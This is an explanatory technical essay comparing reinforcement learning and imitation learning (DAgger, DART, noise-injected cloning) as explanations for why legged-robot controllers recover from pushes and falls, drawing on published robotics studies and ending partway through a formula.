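# Whether legged-robot robustness comes from reinforcement learning or from perturbed training distributions

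## How legged robots are trained and how robustness is measured

Legged robots are machines that walk, run or climb on two or more jointed legs. To keep one upright, a computer must set how hard each motor pushes many times a second as the feet land, slip and lift off. *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives* (Ha, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes two dominant approaches to control. Optimal control computes motion from a physical model of the robot. One version, model predictive control (MPC), repeatedly optimizes a short plan while the robot moves. Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a policy by trial and error to increase its expected total reward. The policy is a function, usually a neural network, that maps what the robot senses to motor commands. Most of the trials take place in simulation, where falls don't damage the robot.

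Robots with policies of this kind often stay on their feet when someone kicks them, loads them with weight or sends them over sand. Two features of the training could explain this. The training rewards outcomes, so a policy that lets the robot fall scores badly. It also disturbs the simulated robot, so the policy is trained in states that an undisturbed walk would never reach.

### From sensors to torque

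A typical four-legged robot has twelve motors, three to a leg. Encoders measure the angle and speed of each joint, and an inertial measurement unit in the trunk measures rotation and the direction of gravity. The policy takes in these readings along with the commanded velocity and, usually, its own previous output. It returns twelve target angles. A proportional-derivative (PD) controller then turns each target into a torque:

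torque = Kp × (target angle − measured angle) − Kd × joint speed

The first term works like a spring that pulls the joint towards its target, and the second works like a damper. *Neuromorphic Reinforcement Learning for Quadruped Locomotion Control on Uneven Terrain* (Han and Sengupta, 2026) uses Kp = 100 and Kd = 2 on a simulated Unitree A1, a small quadruped. With those gains, a motionless joint 0.1 radian (about 6 degrees) short of its target gets 10 N·m of torque, and the controller caps torque at the motor's limit. The policies run at 100 Hz and the PD loop at 1,000 Hz, so each policy output is used for ten torque updates. Many other policies run at 50 Hz.

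Ha and colleagues point out that the joint never reaches its target during the motion. The target is a way of commanding force, so a target that places the foot below the floor makes the leg press down. The spring and damper also resist a small shove before the policy produces a new output, whatever method trained the policy. In *Sampling Strategies for Robust Universal Quadrupedal Locomotion Policies*, Rytz, Ly and Havoutis (2025) varied the spring and damper gains in simulation and found that some combinations gave stable walking while others gave little or none.

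### Reward and expert labels

The quantity that RL tries to raise is the expected return:

J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Here π is the policy, rₜ is the reward at step t, γ is a discount factor just below 1, and E is the average over everything random in the simulation. Dowdy and Chagas Vaz (2026), in *Isaac Sim-to-Real*, trained a policy for the Unitree Go1 quadruped with γ = 0.99 and 50 steps per simulated second, so a reward one second away counts about 61 percent as much as an immediate one. Their reward terms cover speed tracking, gait, foot height, posture and smoothness, but none is specifically for recovering from a push.

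Falling still reduces the reward a policy receives. *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues, 2021) introduced training code that much later work builds on. In that code, any contact between the trunk and the ground counts as a crash and resets the robot. When an episode runs out of time, the code adds the reward the robot could have expected to keep earning, but it adds nothing after a crash.

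The usual algorithm for raising the return is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, call the de facto standard for moving policies from simulation to hardware. In each round, thousands of simulated robots act under the current policy. A second network, the critic, estimates the return to expect from each state. If an action turns out better than the critic's estimate, its advantage A is positive and PPO makes the action more probable in that state; if worse, less probable. The steps are small on purpose. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) defines ρ as the action's new probability divided by its old one, and maximizes the average of

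min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A )

With ε set to 0.2, the objective stops increasing once a good action has become 20 percent more probable. The robots then collect new data with the updated policy, and the process repeats without anyone supplying the correct action.

Behavior cloning does supply it. An expert (a person, an MPC controller, another policy) provides actions on recorded states, and training minimizes the mean squared difference between those actions and the policy's own:

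L(θ) = (1/N) Σ ‖ πθ(sᵢ) − aᵢ ‖²

where θ stands for the network's weights, sᵢ for a recorded state and aᵢ for the expert's action in it. This loss has no term for what happens next. An error of 0.05 radian costs the same in a state where it is harmless as in a state where it tips the robot over. The sum also covers only the states in the recording. Small errors carry the robot away from those states, the copy then acts where nothing has constrained it, and the errors grow, which is why, according to Ha and colleagues, naive copying often fails. The mismatch between the states in the training data and those the policy meets when it acts is called covariate shift, and algorithms such as DAgger and DART reduce it by gathering expert labels in the states that errors or disturbances lead to.

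### Six routes to an off-nominal state

An off-nominal state is one the robot would not enter if it walked undisturbed, such as being tilted, skidding, or having one foot in the wrong place. A robot can reach such states in simulated training in at least six ways.

- Exploration noise is the randomness that an RL policy adds to its own actions while it learns. Rytz and colleagues draw theirs from a Gaussian distribution with a standard deviation of 0.6.
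- Random starting states put the robot in trouble from the first step. *HoloMotion-1 Technical Report* (2026) lists initial tilts of up to 0.1 radian and initial horizontal velocity offsets of up to 0.5 m/s.
- Pushes, or perturbation training, jolt the robot mid-walk. *Walk the PLANC* (2026) describes random changes of up to 0.5 m/s and 0.4 rad/s to a humanoid's base velocity.
- Dynamics randomization varies physical parameters between episodes. Spoljaric, Yan and Lee (2025), in *Variable Stiffness for Robust Locomotion through Reinforcement Learning*, changed the trunk's mass by anything from −1 to +3 kg, and also varied friction, motor strength and a delay of up to 15 ms.
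- Varied terrain trips the robot. Rudin and colleagues raised stairs from 5 to 20 cm and slopes from 0 to 25 degrees as each robot improved.
- Varied commands, or task randomization, force abrupt changes of motion. Seo and colleagues drew a new target velocity every 10 seconds and set it to zero a fifth of the time. A robot that must stop dead from a fast walk has momentum to absorb, much as it does after a shove.

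Ordinary RL training uses most of these at once. Dowdy and Chagas Vaz randomized the starting position, orientation, velocity and joint angles, scaled link masses between 0.8 and 1.3 times their nominal values, drew foot friction from 0.4 to 1.1, made the ground progressively rougher, resampled the commanded velocity every 0.3 to 10 seconds, and pushed the robot every 10 to 15 seconds. PPO also added exploration noise. Seo and colleagues trained two humanoids with pushes, action delay, rough ground, random commands, and varied PD gains, mass and friction. So when such a policy survives a kick, it may have learned to recover because of the reward, or any training method might have done as well with the same perturbations.

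The effect of pushes during training also depends on the learning algorithm. When Seo and colleagues shortened the interval between pushes from 5–10 seconds to 1–3 seconds, PPO struggled, while two off-policy RL algorithms, which reuse old simulation data instead of discarding it, still trained quickly. Xie, Da and colleagues had already written in *Dynamics Randomization Revisited* (2020) that studies sometimes reached conflicting conclusions about which factors, including dynamics randomization, matter.

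### Signal and states as a grid

The way out is to treat the training signal and the states visited as separate choices.

| Training signal | Mostly undisturbed states | Many off-nominal states |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | RL with the pushes and randomization switched off | Ordinary RL training |
| Expert labels | Behavior cloning on clean recordings | Noise-injected cloning; on-policy imitation |

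In noise-injected cloning, noise disturbs the expert while it acts, and the training data record the corrective actions it intended. In on-policy imitation, the student acts and the expert labels the states the student reaches. If exposure to disturbed states produces robustness, both methods should yield robust policies without a reward, and RL without disturbances should yield fragile ones. If optimizing for reward produces robustness, RL policies should be robust even when trained without disturbances, and imitation policies should stay fragile however broad their training data.

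Two of the cells are hard to fill without confounds. RL never trains on undisturbed states alone, because an untrained policy stumbles constantly and exploration noise keeps it stumbling for some time afterwards. Many student policies copy a teacher trained with RL, so the expert labels may pass on behavior that the teacher learned from its reward. An expert built without RL, such as an MPC controller, avoids this second problem.

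### Scoring robustness

Most studies report a success rate, but they define success differently. Rytz and colleagues define the rate as 1 − Nₑ/N, where N is the number of simulated runs (100 in their tests) and Nₑ is the number that ended early because something other than a foot hit the ground or the robot struck itself. Spoljaric and colleagues require the robot to recover from one push and still be walking when the five-second trial ends. *Embedding Classical Balance Control Principles in Reinforcement Learning for Humanoid Recovery* (2026) starts some trials with the robot lying on its back, and counts a success only if the robot's center of mass rises above 0.85 m and stays there for a second while the robot is nearly still and reasonably upright. A humanoid that drops to its knees and gets up again would pass this last test but fail the one used by Rytz and colleagues, because its knees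 touched the ground.

A different kind of score records the largest disturbance the robot survives. Some authors give a force in newtons and others a velocity kick in metres per second, which is the sudden change a simulator makes to the trunk's speed. Impulse, which is force multiplied by duration, links the two, because it equals mass multiplied by change in velocity. The Unitree A1 has a mass of 12 kg. A kick of 0.5 m/s therefore corresponds to

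12 kg × 0.5 m/s = 6 N·s

and a force of 60 N delivers that in 0.1 s. So does 30 N in 0.2 s. ANYmal, a quadruped of about 50 kg, needs 25 N·s for the same kick, or 250 N for 0.1 s.

The conversion treats the robot as a single mass with no other forces acting on it. A simulated kick is instantaneous, whereas a force that lasts 0.1 s spans five steps of a 50 Hz policy, so the legs can start to respond before it ends. Dowdy and Chagas Vaz describe their training push as setting the robot's velocity to a value between −1 and 1 m/s. Taken literally, that slows a robot running forward at 3 m/s by at least 2 m/s but barely affects one already moving at the chosen velocity.

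Some papers don't give enough information to convert their pushes into changes in velocity. *DAMP* (2026) lists training pushes of 50 to 300 N and torques of 25 to 100 N·m, but not the durations needed to calculate impulses. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Unstable Point-Feet Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) divides impulse by the robot's weight, and multiplying the result by gravitational acceleration gives the change in velocity. For example, a push of 4 percent of body weight for one second changes the velocity of a robot of any size by about 0.39 m/s.

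Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *ADP*, combine the two kinds of score by reporting the impulse at which a simulated humanoid still succeeds 80 percent of the time. Their method adds a reward for keeping momentum and contact forces close to those of physically modelled walking. It raised that threshold by 16.7 percent and cut recovery time by 47.9 percent compared with the strongest baseline, which instead rewards natural-looking joint motion. Both policies trained with the same randomization and schedule of pushes, so the difference came from the reward. This is evidence that the content of a reward matters when exposure stays fixed, but expert labels might have produced the same improvement.

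Other tests change the robot or its surroundings. Payload tests add weight to the robot. *Learning Robotic Policy with Imagined Transition* (2025), for example, raises the load from 1 to 20 kg. Terrain tests measure difficulty by slope in degrees or step height in centimetres. Latency tests lengthen the delay, in milliseconds, between a sensor reading and the motor's response. For scale, one step of a 50 Hz policy lasts 20 ms.

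### Why scores do not transfer between tests

A 5 kg payload and a 6 N·s push can't be compared on a common scale. Even two push tests can give different results for reasons unrelated to the policy, including the direction and height of the push and the robot's starting posture. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, the small biped Bolt coped better with pushes to its back and sides than to its front, while the quadruped policies of Spoljaric and colleagues coped worst with pushes from the side. In the humanoid recovery study, recovery rates were highest for low pushes and lowest for high ones. The policy in that study recovered more than half the time from 200 N pushes when the robot started standing or squatting, but less than a quarter of the time from pushes above 100 N when it started sitting or lying down.

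Hardware tests make more convincing demonstrations but are usually worse measurements. Dowdy and Chagas Vaz kicked their Go1 three times, harder each time, and it stumbled without falling, but they did not measure the force. *Booster Lab* (2026) quantifies the disturbance better, using a 10 kg ball released from 1.3 m and estimating an impulse of up to about 50 N·s. That equals the ball's full momentum at the end of such a drop, so the estimate assumes that the robot absorbs all of it and the ball does not bounce.

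A robustness score is also hard to interpret unless readers know the range of disturbances used in training. Rytz and colleagues mark that range on their plots of force, friction and mass, so readers can see which test conditions fall outside it. Spoljaric and colleagues trained with pushes of 50 to 150 N and tested up to 300 N, each lasting 0.1 s. One of their baselines, with fixed high joint stiffness, recovered from 99.75 percent of pushes below 150 N and 81.77 percent of pushes below 300 N. The second figure includes the pushes below 150 N. If the test forces were spread evenly from 50 to 300 N, the published rates imply about 49 percent success between 250 and 300 N.

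Terrain described as "unseen" may also produce states that a policy encountered in training. *PACE* (2026) describes policies that were trained only on flat ground and then tested on sand, gravel and large rocks. They were also tested with increasing payloads, and the baseline failed at 8 kg while the full method still walked with 11.5 kg. The rocks were new, but a policy trained with pushes or slippery floors may already have encountered some of their effects, such as the trunk tilting over a foot that has slid.

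A robot's body also limits its robustness. In tests by Rudin and colleagues, ANYmal almost always climbed stairs with steps of up to 20 cm. That was the highest step in training and also close to the most its legs could manage, so a failure at 25 cm could not be attributed to training alone.

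## The case that optimizing outcomes produces recovery

Many roboticists credit RL itself with the robustness of legged robots, usually when comparing it with controllers that plan using a physical model. Jenelten, He and colleagues (2024) write in *DTC* that RL in simulation gives policies "unprecedented robustness and recovery skills", whereas planning controllers commonly go wrong when the model is inaccurate or one of its assumptions fails. *CTBC* (2025), a study of two-legged robots on wheels, makes the same comparison and credits model-free RL, which learns from trials without planning through a model, with improving robustness and generalization.

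A reward scores what happens after an action. That is the first step in explaining why a reward should teach a robot to recover, something neither remark does.

### From consequences to corrections

Suppose a simulated robot is tipping to the left, and exploration noise swings its left foot further out than the policy's mean action would have. The robot stays up and keeps collecting reward. Its return is higher than the critic's estimate, so PPO makes the wide step more probable, without anyone having to demonstrate the step or know that it was the right response.

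A mistake that leads to a fall loses a lot of reward, however small it looks at the joint. Take an invented robot that earns 1 point per step, at 50 steps per second, with γ = 0.99. If it walks on indefinitely, its return is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. If it makes an error now and falls ten steps later, its return is

(1 − 0.99¹⁰) / (1 − 0.99) ≈ 9.6

The error costs about 90 points.

Because a cloning loss doesn't measure such consequences, it can rank copies of an expert in the wrong order. Suppose two copies are scored at one joint over 1,000 recorded states. Copy A is off by 0.02 radian in every state. Copy B is exact in 999 states but off by 0.5 radian in the one state where the robot has to place a foot to stay upright, so it falls. The mean squared error is 0.0004 for A and 0.00025 for B, so B ranks higher under the cloning loss.

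On this argument, RL has two advantages over copying an expert. It can find responses that no expert supplies, though the robot must find a good response by chance before training can reinforce it. Jenelten and colleagues report that learning algorithms struggle where safe footholds are rare, and that some simulated robots stay put instead of crossing hard terrain, because the few that do so receive more reward on average than the many that try and fail. RL can also concentrate its accuracy where mistakes have serious consequences. This second advantage shrinks as the policy that copies the expert improves, because a copy that made no errors in the states that matter would recover as well as its expert.

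Even a reward for imitation works differently from a cloning loss. Kang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *RL + Model-based Control*, rewarded a quadruped policy for matching motions from a planner that treats the robot as an inverted pendulum. Each term in the reward has the form

exp( −‖(reference value − actual value) / σ‖² )

where σ sets how quickly the reward falls off. The main terms cover trunk height, velocity, turning rate and foot position, so the policy can use any joint commands that bring the body and feet to the right place. Kang and colleagues measured foot positions relative to the trunk, because a disturbance may carry the robot away from its planned path. They report that the policy exploits body rotation and adapts to uneven ground, neither of which the pendulum model can represent, and they attribute this to RL "considering the overall impact of actions". The planner could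 not have supplied labels for either.

### Getting up from a fall

An experiment on ANYmal, then a robot of about 32 kg, supports the argument with a case in which there was no expert to copy. In *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019) trained it to right itself after a fall. Some commercial robots already did this by replaying hand-tuned joint motions, but those motions were slow and ignored the robot's dynamics. Planning a faster recovery was extremely difficult because a fallen ANYmal touches the ground and itself in places that nobody can specify in advance, and its collision model has 41 bodies.

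Hwangbo and colleagues dropped the simulated robot from a height of 1 m with random orientation and joint angles, let it settle for 1.2 seconds, and started training from wherever it lay. The main cost was proportional to

‖(0, 0, −1) − φ‖²

where φ is the direction of gravity in the trunk's own coordinates. The expression equals 0 when the robot is upright, 2 when it lies on its side and 4 when it is upside down. Other costs discouraged high torque, fast joints, slipping, hard impacts and self-collision, and a further group specified leg angles once the trunk had rolled to within 45 degrees of upright. All of these secondary costs started at 30 percent of their full weight and grew during training, so the robot learned to turn over first and to do it gently later. No term described how to roll over. Training used 79 days of simulated time and took eleven hours on a personal computer.

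The policy worked on its first attempt on the real robot. After Hwangbo and colleagues relaxed the limits on joint speed, ANYmal got up from all nine random poses they tried, including one almost upside down and two in which it lay on its own legs. Nine tests is a small sample, since a policy that failed a quarter of the time would still pass all nine about 7.5 percent of the time. But *Robust Recovery Controller for a Quadrupedal Robot using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hwangbo and Hutter, 2019) reports more than 100 tests on ANYmal of a different RL controller, which had three behavior policies and a fourth that chose between them. It succeeded more than 97 percent of the time and took less than 5 seconds. Later work, such as *Learning an Adaptive Fall Recovery Controller for Quadrupeds on Complex Terrains* (2024), aimed to extend RL fall recovery to varied terrain and several robots.

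Hwangbo and colleagues also initially used a reward that favored falling. In their walking tasks, they penalized the gap between commanded and actual velocity. With the usual distance measure, this penalty was so large early in training that a robot scored better by falling, which ended the episode with a fixed penalty. They switched to a penalty with an upper limit. Optimizing outcomes can produce recovery only if the designer makes falling worse than the alternatives.

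### A drone race that separates the optimizer from the objective

Fall recovery shows that RL can discover a response, but not which part of RL is responsible. Song, Romero and colleagues investigated this with a racing drone in *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* (2023). The results apply to legged robots only by analogy, because a drone never has to choose a foothold and the test was whether it flew through every gate on a track.

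Song and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with two controllers based on model predictive control. One tracks a precomputed trajectory that gives the drone's position at every moment, and the other follows a path but adjusts its timing. All three methods relied on a simple model of the drone. Song and colleagues tested them in that model with varied thrust and drag, in a simulator with realistic aerodynamics, and on a real drone.

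| Controller | Success, simple model | Success, realistic simulator | Success, real drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPC, timed trajectory | 44% | 0% | 0% |
| MPC, path with free timing | 76% | 20% | 50% |
| RL | 100% | 100% | 85% |

RL might have outperformed MPC because it optimizes better or because its objective was better. To test the first explanation, Song and colleagues trained an RL policy on MPC's objective, the squared deviation from the timed trajectory. This policy tracked the trajectory less accurately than MPC did, and both performed worse in the realistic simulator.

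To test the second, they ran the same RL algorithm on two objectives, both times without dynamics randomization. One policy tracked the trajectory. The other received, at each step k, the reward

‖g − pₖ₋₁‖ − ‖g − pₖ‖ − 0.01‖ω‖

where g is the center of the next gate, p is the drone's position and ω is its rotation rate. The first two terms give the distance gained towards the gate, and the third is a small charge for spinning. A crash cost 10 points and finishing the race earned 10. In the realistic simulator, the tracking policy failed and the gate policy still cleared every gate. It flew closer to the middle of the gates, which left more room for error.

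The tracking policy's critic gives higher values to positions closer to the reference, while the gate policy's critic gives low values to positions near the edge of a gate, where a small error would cause a crash. This contrast is the closest experimental parallel to the complaint that cloning penalizes harmless and dangerous deviations alike. Extending it to cloning is an inference, because a cloning loss compares actions, while the tracking objective mostly compares positions and velocities.

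Because the algorithm stayed the same and neither policy had randomized dynamics, this is better evidence for the outcome view than the ANYmal result. But it still compares one reward with another and includes no policy trained on expert labels. The gate policy had also trained from varied starting states and with exploration noise. Some of the fragility came from the choice of reference trajectory, since a fastest-possible lap uses all the available thrust and leaves none for corrections. Song and colleagues mention that an earlier team planned the lap with less thrust and tracked it successfully in every run on a real drone. Its laps took 6.12 seconds, against 5.35 for RL.

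### Comparisons on legged robots

Jenelten and colleagues tested two controllers on ANYmal with the same planner. The robot had to cross a floor with a gap that its map did not show. When a conventional controller carried out the plan, the front foot dropped into the gap, the scripted reflexes failed to restore balance, and the robot fell. When an RL policy followed the planner's footholds, the robot got across. The results were consistent over five runs with each controller.

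The policy's reward was mostly for tracking the plan, but during training the planner computed a new plan at each footfall and after every push. The policy therefore never had to follow a trajectory that a disturbance had already made impossible, so its reward doesn't contradict the drone study.

Newer comparisons also favor RL but explain the result differently. *MOBIUS* (2025) describes a robot that can walk on two legs, crawl, climb and roll. In tests that applied 0.1-second velocity disturbances while the robot stood still, its MPC controller failed at about 0.05 m/s, while its RL policy stayed stable up to 0.25 m/s. The paper attributes the difference to the robot's asymmetric dynamics, which are hard to model and cause MPC to make wrong predictions. Even 0.25 m/s is half the size of the jolts some teams routinely use to train humanoids.

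*Cost-Matching Model Predictive Control for Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) keeps MPC as the controller and learns the parameters of its cost and model. In simulation, a Unitree G1 humanoid received three sideways pushes of 18 N for 0.1 s each and one twist of 8 N·m for 0.06 s. The learned version settled sooner than ordinary MPC, with less effort and smoother corrections. Each push delivers only 1.8 N·s, or roughly 0.05 m/s for a robot of about 35 kg, so the test measures how cleanly the robot recovers from a small push. Because learning changed both the cost and the model, the improvement can't be attributed to either one alone.

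Ha and colleagues point out that RL and MPC both optimize a cost or reward. MPC also picks actions for their predicted consequences, but usually over a short horizon and with a simplified model. If RL policies recover better than MPC, then optimizing outcomes in general can't be the reason. Only a narrower claim is defensible, that recovery comes from scoring actions by their long-run consequences in a realistic simulation.

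### Randomized training as a rival explanation

The main objection is that ordinary RL training, including the training of these systems, combines reward with exposure to varied conditions. Jenelten and colleagues pushed the robot hard enough to change its velocity by up to 1 m/s, varied friction from 0.1 to 1.2, and applied random forces to the trunk and feet. They trace the recovery from the hidden gap to simulated errors in the terrain map, which taught the policy to rely on feedback from the legs when the map and the plan were wrong. They also argue from exposure when they write that hand-written rules for special cases become obsolete because "all relevant corner cases are eventually visited during training". Hwangbo and colleagues trained their recovery policy on thousands of fallen poses like those in the test, and also varied the size and position of the robot's collision bodies.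 Ha and colleagues also describe noise added during training as a way to make RL policies robust.

One simulation result in *DTC* directly supports the objection. Jenelten and colleagues retrained an earlier RL method, which had done much worse than theirs, on their own, more varied terrain. It then did as well as their method on ground with plenty of footholds.

Defenders of the outcome view can reply that a policy learns nothing from disturbances without a training signal. If a programmer pushes a simulated robot a million times but supplies no reward and no label, the policy's weights never change. This is correct, but an expert label is also a training signal, so the reply rules out disturbances alone but not disturbances combined with good labels. Defenders still need one of the two advantages from the original argument, either that the expert lacks the right response or that the policy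 trained to imitate it makes its errors where they do the most damage. The first plausibly held for ANYmal's fall recovery in 2019. It is less obvious for a push during a walk, which a competent MPC controller can often handle.

### Predictions

If the outcome view is right, copies of experts built without RL should recover less well than RL policies trained with the same disturbances. Training a cloned MPC controller further with RL should also improve its recovery, even if the disturbances stay the same. The expert must itself be able to recover, since we would learn little about labels from copying a controller that falls over. Copies of RL teachers, such as the rough-terrain controller that Joonho Lee and colleagues built for ANYmal in 2020, don't test this prediction well because their labels come from a policy that was itself trained with RL.

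RL policies should also handle some disturbances outside their training range. A reward that heavily penalizes failure favors behavior with a safety margin, as when the drone kept away from the edges of the gates, and that margin can absorb errors that never occurred in training. On a legged robot, this might mean lifting the feet higher or standing wider. Jenelten and colleagues walked ANYmal over soft foam, a wet whiteboard and a rolling cart for about 45 seconds at a time, and it did not fall in five trials, although its training had included no obstacles that moved or deformed. However, pushes and low friction in training may have produced similar slips and jolts, and they also say that learned policies interpolate well between the states they have visited but extrapolate poorly to new environments. Networks trained on labels also generalize to some extent. Testing the prediction therefore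 requires training an RL policy and an imitation policy on the same range of disturbances, then exposing both to stronger ones. If the imitation policy does equally well, the reward does not explain the extra robustness.

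## The case that exposure to disturbed states produces recovery

The exposure view holds that a policy recovers because its training data contained disturbed states paired with good corrective actions, and that how those actions are found is secondary. RL finds them by trial and error, whereas an expert supplies them directly by labeling the same states. The view starts from the fact that two policies will recover equally well if they give the same joint targets in every state a shove can lead to, whether they were trained with a reward or an expert's labels.

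Supporters of this view can argue that disturbances during recording could reverse the ranking in the invented example, where a cloning loss ranked copy B, which made one large error in the state that mattered, above copy A, which made small errors everywhere. States like that one are rare in recordings of undisturbed walking. If disturbances raised their number from 1 to 100 in every 1,000, and B made the same 0.5-radian error in each, B's mean squared error would be 0.025 against A's 0.0004. The loss would then rank A first, although it still would not measure falling.

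### How small errors compound

If a network trained to imitate clean recordings puts the robot's foot down slightly wrong, the trunk tips further than it ever did in the recordings. The network then has to extrapolate, so its next action is less accurate and tips the trunk even further. Roboticists call this compounding error.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a bound on the damage. Let ε be the probability that the copy picks a wrong action in the states its expert visits, and T the number of steps in a run. If mistakes had no effect on later states, the copy would make about Tε of them. But the chance of a first mistake somewhere in the run is up to Tε, and after it the copy may be wrong at every remaining step, of which there are at most T. The expected extra cost can therefore reach

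T²ε

If ε = 0.001 and T = 1,000 steps (20 seconds at 50 Hz), Tε is one mistake and T²ε is 1,000 mistakes, one at every step of the run. T²ε is a worst case, though Ross and colleagues point out that some problems reach it.

Recording more clean data may not help. Ross and colleagues had a person steer a kart around a video-game track that floats in space, and trained a simple linear controller on the images and steering. The controller fell off just as often after training on 20 laps as after a few, because the laps were nearly identical and the driver rarely had to recover.

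### DAgger

The algorithm that Ross and colleagues proposed, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), collects labels in the states the student gets itself into.

1. The expert controls the robot for some runs, and a student trains on the recorded states and actions.
2. The student takes control. For each state it reaches, the expert provides the action it would have chosen, but the robot carries out the student's action.
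3. The new pairs join all the earlier ones, and a new student trains on the whole pool.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat, and the student that does best in validation becomes the final policy.

In the kart game, a DAgger student collected one lap of data per round and stopped falling off after 15 rounds. Ross and colleagues also tested the method on *Super Mario Bros.*, with a planning program as the expert. A cloned student often got stuck against obstacles because the planner always jumped from some distance away, so its recordings never included a character standing right against a wall. DAgger students also got stuck in early rounds, but the planner labeled those states and the students learned to get out. Neither game used an RL-trained expert, and no student received a reward.

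DAgger can also let the expert take control part of the time. In the Mario tests, a version that halved the expert's share of control each round travelled an average of 3,030 on stages about 4,200 to 4,300 long, against 2,980 when the student had full control after the first round. Ross and colleagues suggest that the student-only data contained too many copies of the same stuck position. The difference is small, but if they are right, coverage depends on the variety of disturbed states as well as their number.

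For DAgger, the extra cost grows in proportion to

uTε

where ε is now the error rate in the states the student itself visits. The constant u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. For an expert that is back to normal within a few steps, u is small and doesn't depend on T. With u = 5 and the earlier values of T and ε, the extra cost is 5 instead of 1,000. For an expert that can't recover, u can be as large as T, and the bound is T²ε again.

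### DART

DAgger puts a half-trained student in control of the robot, which is risky on hardware, and people find it tedious to supply action labels that the robot doesn't carry out. *DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017) instead uses noise-injected cloning, which leaves the expert in control and adds noise to its commands.

They tuned the noise to resemble the student's errors. After each round of demonstrations, they trained a student and compared its actions with the expert's in the recorded states. The covariance of the new noise is the average of

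(student's action − expert's action)(student's action − expert's action)ᵀ

If the student errs mostly at the knees, the method adds noise mostly at the knees. It can also scale the noise to match the error expected of the finished student, since a student usually errs more once it acts alone.

Laskey and colleagues justify adding noise to the expert's actions with a bound on covariate shift. The bound grows with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the student's runs and the expert's, which measures how improbable the student's behavior would be if the expert were acting. An expert without noise would never make the student's mistakes, so the divergence is infinite. Gaussian noise makes it finite by giving every possible mistake some probability. They add that noise brings no benefit if the student can reproduce the expert perfectly and has enough data.

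"DART: Noise Injection for Robust Imitation Learning" (2017) tested DART on moving four simulated bodies forward: Walker, Hopper, Half-Cheetah and Humanoid. To make the task harder, it kept only 50 state–action pairs from each demonstration. DART matched DAgger on all four, while behavior cloning fell short on Walker and Humanoid. On Humanoid, DART needed a third of DAgger's computing time. DART's noise reduced the expert's reward by only 5 percent during data collection, so small disturbances were apparently enough, whereas the policies that DAgger ran along the way earned over 80 percent less than the expert. The expert controls the robot in DART and the learner controls it in DAgger, yet the resulting policies performed equally well, as we would expect if exposure to disturbed states produces recovery. However, the expert in these tests was a policy trained with TRPO, an RL algorithm that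 preceded PPO, so reward may have contributed to its corrections.

In the second experiment, four human supervisors taught a wheeled Toyota robot to push groceries aside in a cupboard and reach a mustard bottle, giving 10 clean demonstrations and then 30 more with each method. The cloned policies succeeded 49 percent of the time and the DART policies 79 percent. Doubling the noise setting lowered DART's success rate to 72 percent, possibly because the disturbances had become too large for the supervisors to correct well. DART achieved this improvement without RL, but the wheeled robot did not have to keep its balance as a legged robot does.

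### Why clean demonstrations can fail exponentially

The T²ε bound counts discrete mistakes, such as pressing the wrong button. Joint targets are continuous, so an imitating policy is nearly always wrong by some small amount, and counting every difference as a mistake makes the bound useless. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that the error in this setting can grow exponentially with the length of the run.

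The theory depends on a definition of stability, which Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, write as

‖xₜ − x′ₜ‖ ≤ Cρᵗ⁻¹‖x₁ − x′₁‖ + C Σ ρᵗ⁻¹⁻ᵏ‖uₖ − u′ₖ‖

Here x and x′ are the states in two runs of the same system, u and u′ are their inputs, the sum covers all steps k before t, C is a constant, and ρ is less than 1. The first term means a difference in starting state dies away. With ρ = 0.9, about 35 percent of it is left after ten steps. The second term means the effect of a disturbance also dies away. A system is open-loop stable if this holds without feedback from a policy, and closed-loop stable if it holds while the expert is in control and u stands for disturbances added to the expert's commands. A walking robot is normally stable only in the closed-loop sense, because it topples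 if nothing corrects its balance.

A policy trained to copy a stable expert may not be stable itself. A good expert corrects deviations quickly, so recordings made without disturbances stay close to a few paths. They show the correct actions on those paths but little about how the actions should change when the robot leaves them. A copy can therefore fit the recordings almost perfectly and still respond to a deviation too weakly or in the wrong direction. If deviations grow by 10 percent per control step, an error of 1 mm becomes about 117 mm after 50 steps, which take one second at 50 Hz.

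Simchowitz and colleagues prove this by constructing two systems, each with its own expert. Each expert stabilizes its own system but would destabilize the other, and the demonstrations don't contain enough information to tell which system the learner faces. Whatever policy the learner chooses, its error grows exponentially in one of them. This holds even if both systems are open-loop stable, as long as the learned policy is a smooth function of the current state with at most a fixed amount of noise. More elaborate policies can avoid this error growth in stable systems, but if the system may be open-loop unstable, no algorithm that learns only from clean demonstrations can avoid it in the worst case.

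The theorem covers offline RL, which trains on a fixed set of recordings without trying anything out. This is a strong argument for the exposure view, because optimizing for reward doesn't make up for data that come only from undisturbed expert runs. Ordinary RL in simulation is outside the theorem because it collects its own data, and defenders of the exposure view would say that this is why it works. The theorem doesn't establish this, since simulated trials provide new states and new rewards together. It also describes the worst case in a family of systems, and the problem may be far less severe for a particular robot.

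### What noise injection guarantees

Simchowitz and colleagues also proved that plain behavior cloning avoids the exponential growth if the expert's data are sufficiently spread out, even in an open-loop unstable system. Zhang and colleagues showed that adding random noise, equally strong in every direction, to the expert's commands produces suitable data. Unlike DAgger and DART, their method collects all its data at once, without running or examining a student.

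Adding noise to the expert's motor commands during data collection works because the errors of a policy trained to imitate the expert also reach the robot through its motors. The noise therefore pushes the robot in the same directions as those errors would, and furthest in the directions where errors grow fastest. As a result, the data are densest where the policy most needs to learn how the expert's action changes. The policy gets little data in directions where deviations fade by themselves, but it doesn't need much there.

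Under their assumptions, the squared gap between the copy's run and the expert's is at most a constant times

(T/σ²) × training error

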